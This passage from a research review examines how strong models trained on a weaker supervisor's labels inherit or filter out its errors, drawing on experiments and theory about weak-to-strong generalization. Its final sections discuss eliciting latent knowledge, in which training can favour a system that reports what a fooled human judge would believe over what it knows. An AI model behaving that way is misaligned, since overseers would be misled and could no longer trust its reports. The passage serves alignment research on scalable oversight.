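The probe was right 72 percent of the time on the original strong model and 78 percent of the time on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels gave 82 percent, so fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60 percent of the 10-point gap. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of models fine-tuned on weak labels.

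Training on weak labels can therefore make the right answer easier to read from a model's activations, even while some of its outputs remain wrong. This is plausible because most weak labels are right, so fitting them still teaches the model which distinctions matter. The final step from activations to answer is also trained to fit the wrong labels, but the probe replaces that step with one trained on clean labels.

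This is weaker evidence of deference than it may seem. The probe needed clean labels to find the right answers, and an overseer may not have any. The 78 percent is also an average over all questions, so it doesn't show how often the right answer was available on the questions the supervisor got wrong, which are the ones that matter for copying.

### Does the pattern by size hold in newer models?

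Nobody seems to have counted copied errors by model size again using newer models. But a rough check is possible because Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose OLMo2 results showed why PGR can mislead, report accuracies for strong models of several sizes trained by the same supervisor. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Strong model | Before fine-tuning | After weak labels | After clean labels | Cost of weak labels | Highest possible agreement on errors |
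|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 4.5 | 54% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 6.5 | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 2.1 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 1.4 | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 30% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B, with 43.1 percent accuracy, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 52.6 percent.)

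The last column gives the largest share of its supervisor's errors that the strong model could have matched, assuming every mistake it made was a match. Qwen3-14B got 14.0 percent of the questions wrong after training on weak labels, and its supervisor got 47.4 percent wrong, so the model can't have matched more than 14.0/47.4, or 30 percent, of its supervisor's errors. This limit falls with size in both families because larger models make fewer errors of any kind, so the fall alone doesn't show that larger models match fewer of their supervisor's errors.

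How far accuracy falls short of what clean labels would have given is closer to what an overseer wants to know. This shortfall does not consistently shrink as the strong model gets larger. In OLMo2 it rises from 4.5 to 6.5 points. In Qwen3 it rises from 0.8 points for the smallest strong model to 2.1 for the next, then falls to 1.0 for the largest. It is unclear why the two families differ.

Some of what models gain from weak labels probably has little to do with the supervisor's knowledge. When OLMo2-1B trained on its own answers, its accuracy rose from 43.1 to 49.0 percent, almost as high as the 49.6 percent it reached after training on correct answers. It can't have learned new facts from its own answers, so it probably learned the format of the questions.

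Tasks that involve judging someone else's work still look difficult. Wen and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B supervise Qwen3-4B in judging chat responses, mathematical solutions and computer code. Most of the standard methods they tuned by hand reached a PGR of only about 0.2. On the science and everyday questions in the table, PGR ranges from 0.83 to 0.97, but those strong models already knew most of the answers before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues also deliberately made their tasks hard and included test questions from different sources than the training data.

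A smaller gap between the models may help, as it did in chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a special method for training chat models, reports larger gains for a 7B model with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one. But the 7B supervisor is presumably also better, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

### Copying whole solutions

Most of these tests use short answers, which show little about how the supervisor reached them. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to imitate a 4B model more closely. The 8B model wrote solutions to problems, and at each word the training moved its next-word probabilities towards the 4B model's.

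The 8B model didn't surpass the smaller models it was trained to imitate word by word. The 4B model, which had already had extra training in mathematics, averaged 48.8 percent on four sets of competition problems. The 8B model rose from 17.0 to 46.5 percent by imitating it. On programming problems, the 8B model rose from 57.6 to 58.7 percent, while the smaller model trained for programming scored 61.5. These supervisors were weaker only in size, since both scored higher than the 8B model did before its training.

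Yu and colleagues got past this limit in mathematics by teaching the 8B model how extra training had changed the 4B model's probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. For each possible next word, they subtracted the 4B model's score before that training from its score afterwards, and added the difference to the 8B model's own score. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions of the 4B model have in common, which should include many of their weaknesses. The 8B model then reached 51.8 percent, above the 4B expert.

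### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train models to solve problems. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the label, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong label can then mislead the model only if at least one attempt reaches that wrong answer.

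In the method they study, each attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The training then strengthens or weakens the attempt according to

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem whose label is wrong. If no attempt matches the label, every reward is 0, so no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If two attempts match it, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Those two attempts get *A* = 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and the other six, including any that were right, get about −0.6.

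Reinforcement learning therefore tends to strengthen errors that the model already makes sometimes. If a weak supervisor makes a mistake that the strong model never would, reinforcement learning can't pass it on. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the model towards every wrong label.

Labels that match none of a model's attempts still limit how much it learns. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the labels with strings it was unlikely to produce. The model's average score on six tests started at 24.8 percent. It rose to 44.5 percent with 10 percent of the labels replaced, but only to 36.1 percent with half of them replaced. The model improved less in the second case because it had fewer useful problems to learn from, not because it copied the replaced labels. The harm from weak labels in the table above may partly have the same cause.

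Yang and colleagues also found a parallel to the late errors in Burns and colleagues' experiments. When half the labels were wrong, the model's accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose almost as fast as on the correctly labelled ones, apparently because what it learned from the correct labels carried over. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind.

How much wrong labels harm a model depends strongly on what it learned before. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics in their original training, still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong. But they did worse on unfamiliar graph puzzles once half the labels were wrong. Llama models did worse at that same level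 on mathematics and science, and on mathematics they fitted wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges earlier research which reported that models learned almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined a set of supposedly wrong labels from that research and found that at least 16 percent were right, because the answer key had missed valid answers or the software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After they removed these, a Qwen model trained only on wrong labels scored 8 to 10 percent lower than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in the required format. Even when only 10 percent of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 percent.

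The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that a model can improve despite many wrong labels, while Zhu and Kang emphasise that it would have improved more with correct ones. Some of the labels that Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong may also have been right, since they too relied on an answer key to judge the model's answers.

A weak supervisor's real errors may do less harm than these deliberately chosen ones. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' tests of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.3 percent of the test problems. Training on its labels for other problems still raised Qwen3-8B's score from 18.9 to 26.0 percent, while training on correct labels raised it to 27.4 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 3.3 points lower with weak labels than with correct ones, compared with 1.4 points lower for Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that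 weak labels harm larger models less, but it is only one comparison.

### Errors made by people

The wrong labels in these studies came from models or from deliberate changes, and an overseer's errors may be quite different. Zhu and Kang studied the effect of human errors using a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query that someone had written to find the answer. They checked 600 of the pairs and corrected 372. They then trained five models on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separate set that had also been corrected.

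The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower with the original labels, so human errors hurt even the largest model. However, the scores don't show whether the models repeated the annotators' mistakes or only learned less from the bad examples. The people who wrote the queries may also have known more about databases than some of the models.

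### What makes copying more or less likely

The supervisor's accuracy is only a rough guide to how much of its error a strong model will copy, because the model can filter out some kinds of error and not others, as Li and Cai also argue from theory. Relevant knowledge seems to offer some protection against copying. The difference between Qwen and Llama suggests this, but the two families differ in many ways, so Rahman and colleagues also changed what a single Llama model knew. They trained it on 52 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. After this, the model could improve even when 70 percent of the labels were wrong. The same model made no meaningful progress when it was trained on the worked solutions without the extra mathematical text.

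Burns and colleagues got a similar result in reward modelling without adding any clean labels. Before using the weak labels, they trained the strong model on the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Familiarity with the conversations apparently helped the model learn what the labels were about.

Adding more weak labels can eventually make a strong model copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. The model needs enough labels to learn the task, but with unlimited labels and enough capacity, it should learn to reproduce the supervisor completely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that an intermediate number works best. It cites large experiments with language models in which adding labels eventually removed the strong model's advantage, even when it was much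 more capable than its supervisor. Longer training can have the same effect, as it did in Burns and colleagues' experiments. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes this pattern in small artificial networks, which do better than their supervisor early on but get worse with too much training.

A strong model can do worse than copy its supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when supervisors label data unlike the data they learned from, such as a different kind of image. Ordinary training on these weak labels often left the strong model less accurate than its supervisors. A model that copied every error would have matched its supervisor's accuracy, so these models must also have made new mistakes.

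## Which supervisor errors does training pass on, and which does it filter out?

A strong model filters out most random errors and some systematic ones, but experiments alone don't explain why it learns one systematic error and drops another. Researchers can work out the reason exactly for very simple models. In the simplest case, training minimises the average squared difference between the model's answers and the labels, and the model learns whatever part of the supervisor's error it can represent.

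### Errors the model can't represent

Suppose a weak supervisor grades essays. The right grade is *f*, and the supervisor gives *f* + *e*, where *e* is its error. It adds 2 points to long essays and takes 2 from short ones, and it adds 1 point for neat handwriting and takes 1 off for messy handwriting. Half of the essays are long, half are neat, and length, handwriting and quality are unrelated. The supervisor is then off by 3 points on half of the essays and by 1 point on the rest, so its average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. This equals 2² + 1² because the two parts of the error are independent and add together.

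Let S be the set of functions that a model can represent, and assume that S also contains every sum and multiple of those functions. Least-squares training finds the function in S that is closest to the labels. This is the projection of the labels onto S, written P. If S contains the right grade, projection leaves it unchanged, and the trained model gives

P(*f* + *e*) = P*f* + P*e* = *f* + P*e*.

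The model learns P*e*, the part of the error inside S, and drops the rest.

A model that reads typed copies of the essays can't represent handwriting, but it learns to reward length, so its squared error is 4. A model that sees only a photograph of the first page can represent handwriting but not length, so its squared error is 1, although the supervisor is equally wrong in both cases. This assumes that each model can work out the right grade from what it sees.

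The handwriting error disappears from the first model because, among essays that look the same when typed, about as many had a point added as had one taken away. The model fits these scores best by predicting their average, in which the errors cancel. Random errors cancel in the same way, because nothing in the model's input predicts them.

A model may also be unable to represent the right grade. Let *A* be the squared error that would remain after training on clean labels. The model's squared error is *A* plus the squared size of P*e*, so the model beats the supervisor only if the squared error it filters out is larger than *A*. Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors with a squared error of 5 produce a model with a squared error of 3 when the larger part of the supervisor's error lies outside S, and 6 when it lies inside. Setting *A* = 2 in the essay example gives the same numbers.

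This account seems to imply that stronger models copy more of their supervisors' errors, since a model that could represent everything would filter out nothing. Yet Burns and colleagues found that larger models matched fewer of their supervisors' errors. The theories below offer several possible explanations.

### What disagreement with the labels shows

The error that a model drops shows up as disagreement between its answers and the labels it trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the average squared disagreement the misfit, and prove that

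model's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

In the essay example, the two sides are equal. The typed-copy model disagrees with its labels only about handwriting, so its misfit is 1 and its error is 5 − 1 = 4. The equality follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the handwriting error that the model drops is at right angles to everything in S.

The proof holds for any kind of supervisor error, but it requires several assumptions about the model and its training. Error must be measured as squared error. The functions available to the model must form a convex set, so any blend of two of them is also available. One of these functions must be exactly right, and training must find the best fit to an unlimited supply of labels. A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions by adding error terms. One of these terms shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels, so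 halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

The convexity assumption holds when developers freeze a pretrained model and train only its last layer. The frozen part turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. In this setting, a strong model's advantage is a better representation, not a wider choice of functions. A good representation makes the truth easy to express as a weighted sum and may make the supervisor's errors hard to express, which is one way a stronger model could copy fewer of them.

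Charikar and colleagues also show that size alone doesn't make a model strong. When they gave a two-layer network and an eight-layer network very little data for learning representations, the two-layer network learned a better representation. After they trained the eight-layer network on the two-layer network's labels, it was less accurate than its supervisor.

In tests on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, the model's improvement over its supervisor almost equaled the misfit, which is how much the model disagreed with the supervisor's labels. An overseer can measure misfit without knowing any right answers, but can't tell from it alone whether the model is better or worse than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy. A model may disagree with its labels because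 it has dropped their errors or because it can't represent the truth.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the measure of error that developers normally minimise when they train language models. Convexity is harder to keep here, because blending the probabilities from two such models usually gives probabilities that no single model of that kind would produce. The paper therefore allows the trained model to be a blend of *k* models, and adds an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows.

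Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, assume neither convexity nor a model that can represent the truth. Their inequality averages over the randomness in training both models, and it has an extra term that is zero when the strong model predicts the average answer of all the supervisors that could have led to it. Such a model drops the quirks of its particular supervisor but keeps any error that all of those possible supervisors would make, because averaging doesn't remove an error they share.

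### Wrong labels surrounded by right ones

A model can correct a wrong label if it treats similar inputs alike and most of those inputs have correct labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which the supervisor is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It would mislabel "It's incredible that anyone paid to see this." But a model that gives the same answer to most paraphrases of a sentence can't easily learn that mistake, because it would then also mislabel paraphrases that the rule labels correctly.

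How well this works depends on how closely the right and wrong labels mix. Lang and colleagues measure the mixing with a number *c*, which they call expansion. If *c* is 0.85, then any sizable group containing 10 percent of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among at least 8.5 percent of the wrongly labelled ones. For a model that treats all neighbours alike, their theorem says roughly that

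model's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5*c*),

where α is the share of labels that are wrong. When *c* is 0, this only says that the model's error can't exceed its disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error, which is true of any model. When *c* is above 2/3, the last term becomes negative, so the model can be more accurate than its agreement with the labels would suggest.

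Lang and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the representation from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model.

| Reviews that the rule labelled | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper limit on the model's error, from a tighter form of the theorem | 5% | 37% |
| Model's error, worst of five training runs | 4% | 35% |

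The model corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did not reduce the total number of errors on positive ones. It also did fairly well on reviews the rule hadn't labelled, with error rates of 16 percent on negative reviews and 29 percent on positive ones.

How many errors a model copies also depends on how it represents the text. A model that only counts words could give all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. It is much simpler than SentenceBERT, but it copies more errors because it can easily express its supervisor's rule.

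Misconceptions are hard to correct this way. A supervisor that attributes the seasons to Earth's distance from the sun will probably mislabel every paraphrase of the question, so the wrong labels will have few right ones near them. *c* will then be close to zero, and treating similar questions alike will spread the error instead of removing it.

### Errors the model learns slowly

Training can also filter out errors that the model is able to represent, if it stops before the model learns them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The supervisor has few units and the strong model has many. With enough training, the strong model copies all of the supervisor's mistakes, but if training stops early, it can do much better than the supervisor.

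This works because the model learns different patterns at different speeds. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, write the share of a pattern that the model has learned by time *t* as

1 − *e*^(−ψ*t*),

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and ψ is the pattern's speed. Suppose the right answer is a pattern with ψ = 1 and the supervisor's error is a pattern with ψ = 0.01. At *t* = 5, the model has learned 99.3 percent of the right answer and only 4.9 percent of the error. At *t* = 500, it has learned 99.3 percent of the error as well.

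Early stopping can't help if the student learns the error at least as quickly as the truth. Simple errors, such as those on long questions in Burns and colleagues' experiments, are therefore harder to filter out this way.

Early stopping also has a limit. Medvedev and colleagues showed that the strong model's error can't fall below the order of the supervisor's error squared, on a scale where a model that always answers zero has a squared error of 1. In one case, they proved that it can fall to about the supervisor's error to the power of 1.49. Oliveira and Paquette then found that it can reach the square, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could train a model with an error of around 0.01.

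Their formulas also explain why the limit is the square of the supervisor's error. When the right answer consists of patterns that all have the same speed, a supervisor with a squared error of 0.1 captures 90 percent of it on average. The missing tenth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to that error. The other 0.09 comes from false patterns that depend on which random units the supervisor has. Stopping training early can remove most of the 0.09, but it can't restore the tenth that is missing from the labels.

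Oliveira and Paquette prove this for a simplified version of the networks. They assume that it also holds for the real ones, and their simulations support this assumption. The improvement can also be smaller when the right answer combines patterns that are learned at different speeds, because a stopping time that suits the fast patterns may be too early for the slow ones.

A penalty on large weights has a similar effect to early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reports that, with a suitable penalty, a strong model's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as training resources grow. This isn't possible in linear regression without a penalty.

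### Too few labels to copy everything

A model can improve on an equally capable supervisor even without a penalty or early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi study two linear models with the same inputs, capacity and training rule. The first learns from noisy but otherwise correct labels, and the second learns only from the first's answers. Both train until they fit their labels perfectly.

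Suppose each model has 1,000 adjustable weights and the second is trained on 200 labels from the first. Many settings of the weights fit those labels exactly, and training produces the one with the smallest weights. The second model therefore reproduces the first in only 200 of 1,000 directions. If the first model's weights contain more noise than truth in the other 800 directions, the second model is more accurate than its supervisor.

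How many labels are too few or too many depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary. In some cases, two separate ranges of label counts are useful, with a harmful range between them. If the second model has more units than the first, either the number of labels or the number of units can filter out errors, depending on which is scarcer. When units are scarcer, extra labels help.

Improving on a supervisor is therefore weak evidence that a model has information its supervisor lacks. The second model in this example had no such information, and it improved only because it had too little information to copy its supervisor completely.

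### Background cues and unusual examples

Supervisor errors that come from a misleading cue are more troublesome than those that cancel out or follow patterns the model learns slowly. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor trained on such photographs may label a cow on sand as a camel. Researchers call the link between background and label a spurious correlation, because the background predicts the label in most of the data but doesn't determine it.

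Whether a model filters out this kind of error depends on which examples the supervisor labels. In the essay example, the handwriting error cancelled out because half of the essays were neat. If 90 percent were neat, the supervisor would add an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points for handwriting. The model trained on typed copies would still have no information about handwriting, but it could learn to add 0.8 to every grade. On a test with equal numbers of neat and messy essays, this would increase its squared error by 0.64.

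Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a minority group of examples with an unusual background. They compare the group's share of the supervisor's own training data with its share of the examples the supervisor then labels. If the shares are equal, the strong model always improves on its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the strong model may not improve on its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

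In one of their examples, the minority group makes up 40 percent of the supervisor's training data but only 10 percent of the examples it labels, and the test has equal numbers from each group. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and weak labels are unlimited, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: *p* + (0.5 − 0.4)²*s* = *p* + 0.01*s*

strong model: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)²*s* = 1 + 0.09*s*.

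Here *p* is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and *s* measures how far apart the two groups are. The strong model gains by ignoring the supervisor's background features, which reduces *p* to 1, but loses because the supervisor's background errors no longer average out over the new examples. The loss exceeds the gain when *s* is greater than 12.5(*p* − 1). With one background feature, this happens when the groups' averages are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

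Liu and colleagues checked the pattern with five pretrained image models and four sets of pictures, training only the models' last layers. One set, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds, mostly against the expected background. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the strong model's advantage grew as the pictures the supervisor labelled became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from biased data, the advantage shrank instead. An overseer who adds unusual examples to balance the data may therefore reduce the strong model's advantage if the supervisor is still biased.

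As a remedy, they propose first training the strong model on the weak labels as usual, then retraining it on only the examples where it is most confident. They also limit the penalty for disagreeing with a label, so that wrong labels influence the model less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a mean of 4 to 12 percent depending on the set of pictures. For the group on which the model did worst, the mean improvement was 21 percent on Waterbirds and 4 to 8 percent on two other sets.

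These are improvements over ordinary training on weak labels, so they don't show how much of the harm remains. When the supervisor is biased and the pictures are balanced, the method works by making the data more like the biased data that the supervisor learned from. This happens because the strong model tends to be less confident about pictures with unusual backgrounds, and the method keeps only the confident ones. Selecting examples this way added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points of accuracy in that setting, while limiting the penalty added only 0.5 to 1.0.

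### The more accurate supervisor may train the worse model

Suppose there are two more essay graders. One adds or takes away 1.5 points for length and ignores handwriting, which gives a squared error of 2.25. The other adds or takes away 1 point for length and 2 for handwriting, which gives a squared error of 5. The first grader is more accurate, but a model that reads typed copies has a squared error of 2.25 if it learns from the first grader and only 1 if it learns from the second.

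Li and Cai prove that this problem is general. Even if an overseer knows how large every supervisor's errors are and how much they overlap, the trained model's error could lie anywhere between *A*, its error when trained on clean labels, and *A* plus the supervisor's whole error. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the model was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when they were more structured. Li and Cai constructed these supervisors, so the figures don't show how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

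An overseer without clean labels might hope to learn more by collecting unlimited answers from several supervisors. Li and Cai show why this can fail with two imaginary worlds. Each question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each feature is independently +1 or −1. In both worlds, two supervisors give the answers

supervisor 1: 2*u* + *z* + *v*

supervisor 2: −2*u* + *z* − *v*.

The model can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*. The right answer is ½*u* + *v* in the first world and −½*u* − *v* in the second. Working out the squared errors gives very different results:

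| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Model trained by supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Model trained by supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels produces a model that is worse than supervisor 1 in the first world and better in the second. Yet the questions, the supervisors' answers and the trained models are identical in both worlds, so the overseer can't tell which world she is in without clean labels. If she hedges by weighting the supervisors equally, the model's error is 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best weights.

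The table also shows that a large improvement over the supervisor can be a bad sign. In the first world, the model does 3 points better than its supervisor when trained by supervisor 2 and 1 point worse when trained by supervisor 1. It still performs much better overall when trained by supervisor 1, so an overseer who chose the supervisor that the model improved on most would choose the wrong one.

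Even the best weights leave an error that comparing the supervisors can't reveal. Both supervisors add *z*, which is not part of the right answer in either world. Subtracting one supervisor's answer from the other's gives 4*u* + 2*v*, so *z* cancels out. Their answers would not change if *z* did belong in the right answer. Similarly, comparing supervisors can't distinguish a misconception they all share from a fact they all know.

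### What a few clean labels add

A single reliable label can be enough to tell the two worlds apart. For a question with *u* = *v* = 1, the right answer is 1.5 in the first world and −1.5 in the second.

Real overseers face more than two possibilities, but Li and Cai show that they may still need few clean labels to choose weights for their supervisors. The extra error from choosing imperfect weights is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean labels and *d* is the number of unknown quantities that affect the choice. With five supervisors, *d* is at most 4, however large the strong model is. But good weights can't remove an error that all the supervisors share. To remove one, the overseer would have to use the clean labels to correct the model itself, or find a supervisor without the error.

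Clean labels may also miss rare kinds of question. If a supervisor is wrong about a topic that makes up 1 percent of questions, 100 clean labels chosen at random have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including no question on that topic. Adding more of the supervisor's labels can't correct the error, because those labels are wrong on that topic too.

### How far this applies to language models

Most of these results concern models that learn a weighted sum of fixed features. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too, so there may be no fixed set S that filters out an error. Liu and colleagues froze their image models' features, and Li and Cai tested their theory only on simulated data.

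Learning new features can help a model correct its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, describes pictures with an easy sign of the right label, a hard sign, or both. A dog's face might be the easy sign and its tail the hard one. The supervisor can use only the easy sign, and guesses when a picture lacks it. Its labels are correct for pictures with both signs, and from these the strong model can learn to recognise the tail. The strong model can then correctly label pictures that show only the tail, even though the supervisor's labels for them are no better than chance. This requires enough pictures with both signs.

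A language model also starts with knowledge, whereas the model in the early-stopping theory starts by answering zero to everything. If a model already gave every right answer, then under the same equations each training step would add more of the supervisor's error, and it would be best not to train at all. Real models fall somewhere in between, which fits the drops in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw late in training.

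Squared error also differs from the share of wrong answers that a model copies. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and the supervisor's error lowers this to 0.7. The model has learned part of the error but still chooses the right answer. An error can therefore count as inherited under the theory without adding to the number of copied wrong answers.

The theory also doesn't distinguish a model that has lost the right answer from one that is deferring to its supervisor, because the equations represent only the model's answer. A linear model treats labels as numbers to fit, whoever supplied them. But a language model has read a lot of text by people who make mistakes, and may be able to predict which mistakes a particular supervisor will make.

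## What changes when the model can predict its supervisor or shares its misconceptions?

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of text that people wrote, so it gets a lot of practice at reproducing what people say, including their mistakes. A model with a human supervisor may therefore be able to predict the supervisor's mistakes, and may already make some of them itself. In most of the experiments described so far, the supervisor was a small model, whose mistakes are probably less familiar to the model being trained.

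### Small-model errors and human errors

Burns and colleagues say their experiments are limited because their strong models weren't pretrained to imitate small ones. This may be why the larger models matched fewer of their supervisors' errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, and may fit human errors much more easily. A strong model may be unable to represent a small model's error easily, or may learn it slowly, but it is more likely to already represent a popular human misconception.

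A second limit is that many of the test questions resemble things people discuss online, so the strong models had probably already seen some of the answers and only needed the weak labels to bring them out. Answers that no one has written down may be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly avoids this problem, because the newer image models had learned from pictures without labels and still did better than their supervisor.

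Both limits suggest that the published results are too optimistic about human supervisors. Burns and colleagues propose checking this directly by having third-grade children label the questions for a strong model.

### Telling the truth or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using labels from people who watch the video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows the camera a picture of it. If the system predicts this video by predicting what the thief will do, it has information that the diamond is gone.

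The system could learn to answer the question in two ways. It could report whether the diamond is there based on its own representation of the room, or it could predict what a person watching the video would believe and report that. Suppose the developers have 1,000 labelled videos, and the thief's screen fools the judge in 20 of them.

| What the system reports | Matches when the judge is right (980 videos) | Matches when the judge is fooled (20 videos) | Total |
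|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is there | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| What the judge would believe | 980 | 20 | 100% |

Training on these labels favours predicting the judge over reporting the truth. If the developers could find and drop the 20 bad labels, both methods would match all 980 that remain, so training would not favour either one. If a later theft fooled people, the system might still repeat their mistaken belief. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on this case, where both methods fit the labels equally well.

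A system that predicts the judge has learned to treat every question about the diamond as a question about what the judge believes. It is deferring to the judge, but it would give the same answer in private, unlike some people who go along with a group they disagree with.

Predicting the judge helps only when the judge's mistakes are predictable. Suppose that 15 of the 20 wrong labels came from lapses of attention that could have happened on any video. Even a perfect model of the judge would predict the right label on those 15, so the advantage would shrink from 20 videos to five. Misconceptions are therefore a bigger problem here than lapses, because they cause predictable mistakes.

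The truthful method may also be simpler to learn. It only requires the system to find where its own model of the room represents the diamond, while predicting the judge requires a model of how people interpret everything they see. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalising complexity during training.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the truthful method could become the more complicated one. If the system tracked individual atoms, it would need a complicated rule to identify the ones that make up a diamond. That rule could grow as the system's picture of the world became more detailed, while a model of human judgement would stay the same size. They admit that this example isn't very realistic. They are more hopeful about penalising slow answers, since the system has already worked out where the diamond is and may only need to look it up. But this may not help enough if the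 training videos are easy for a simulated person to interpret.

The simplicity argument is weaker still for a language model, because the model has already learned a lot about human judgement from human text and could reuse this to predict a judge. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is likely, but they leave it out of their main argument because they think a system could learn to simulate people without it.

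Another objection appears in a LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al.)*. Training strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded answers, so it may not find the method that would earn the most reward. A system that started by telling the truth might never try predicting the judge. This seems most plausible for reinforcement learning, which only strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives.

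The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward systems whose answers depend more on their internal state. The counterexample is a system that still predicts the judge, but uses its internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations the judge would consider possible.

The argument shows that training could favour predicting the judge, but not that it usually does. How often it does depends partly on how well models can predict specific human mistakes.

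### Predicting a pupil's mistake

Researchers who build simulated pupils, mainly for human teachers and AI tutors to practise on, have tested this ability. According to *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), most earlier simulations tried to reproduce a pupil's general skill level rather than a specific misconception.

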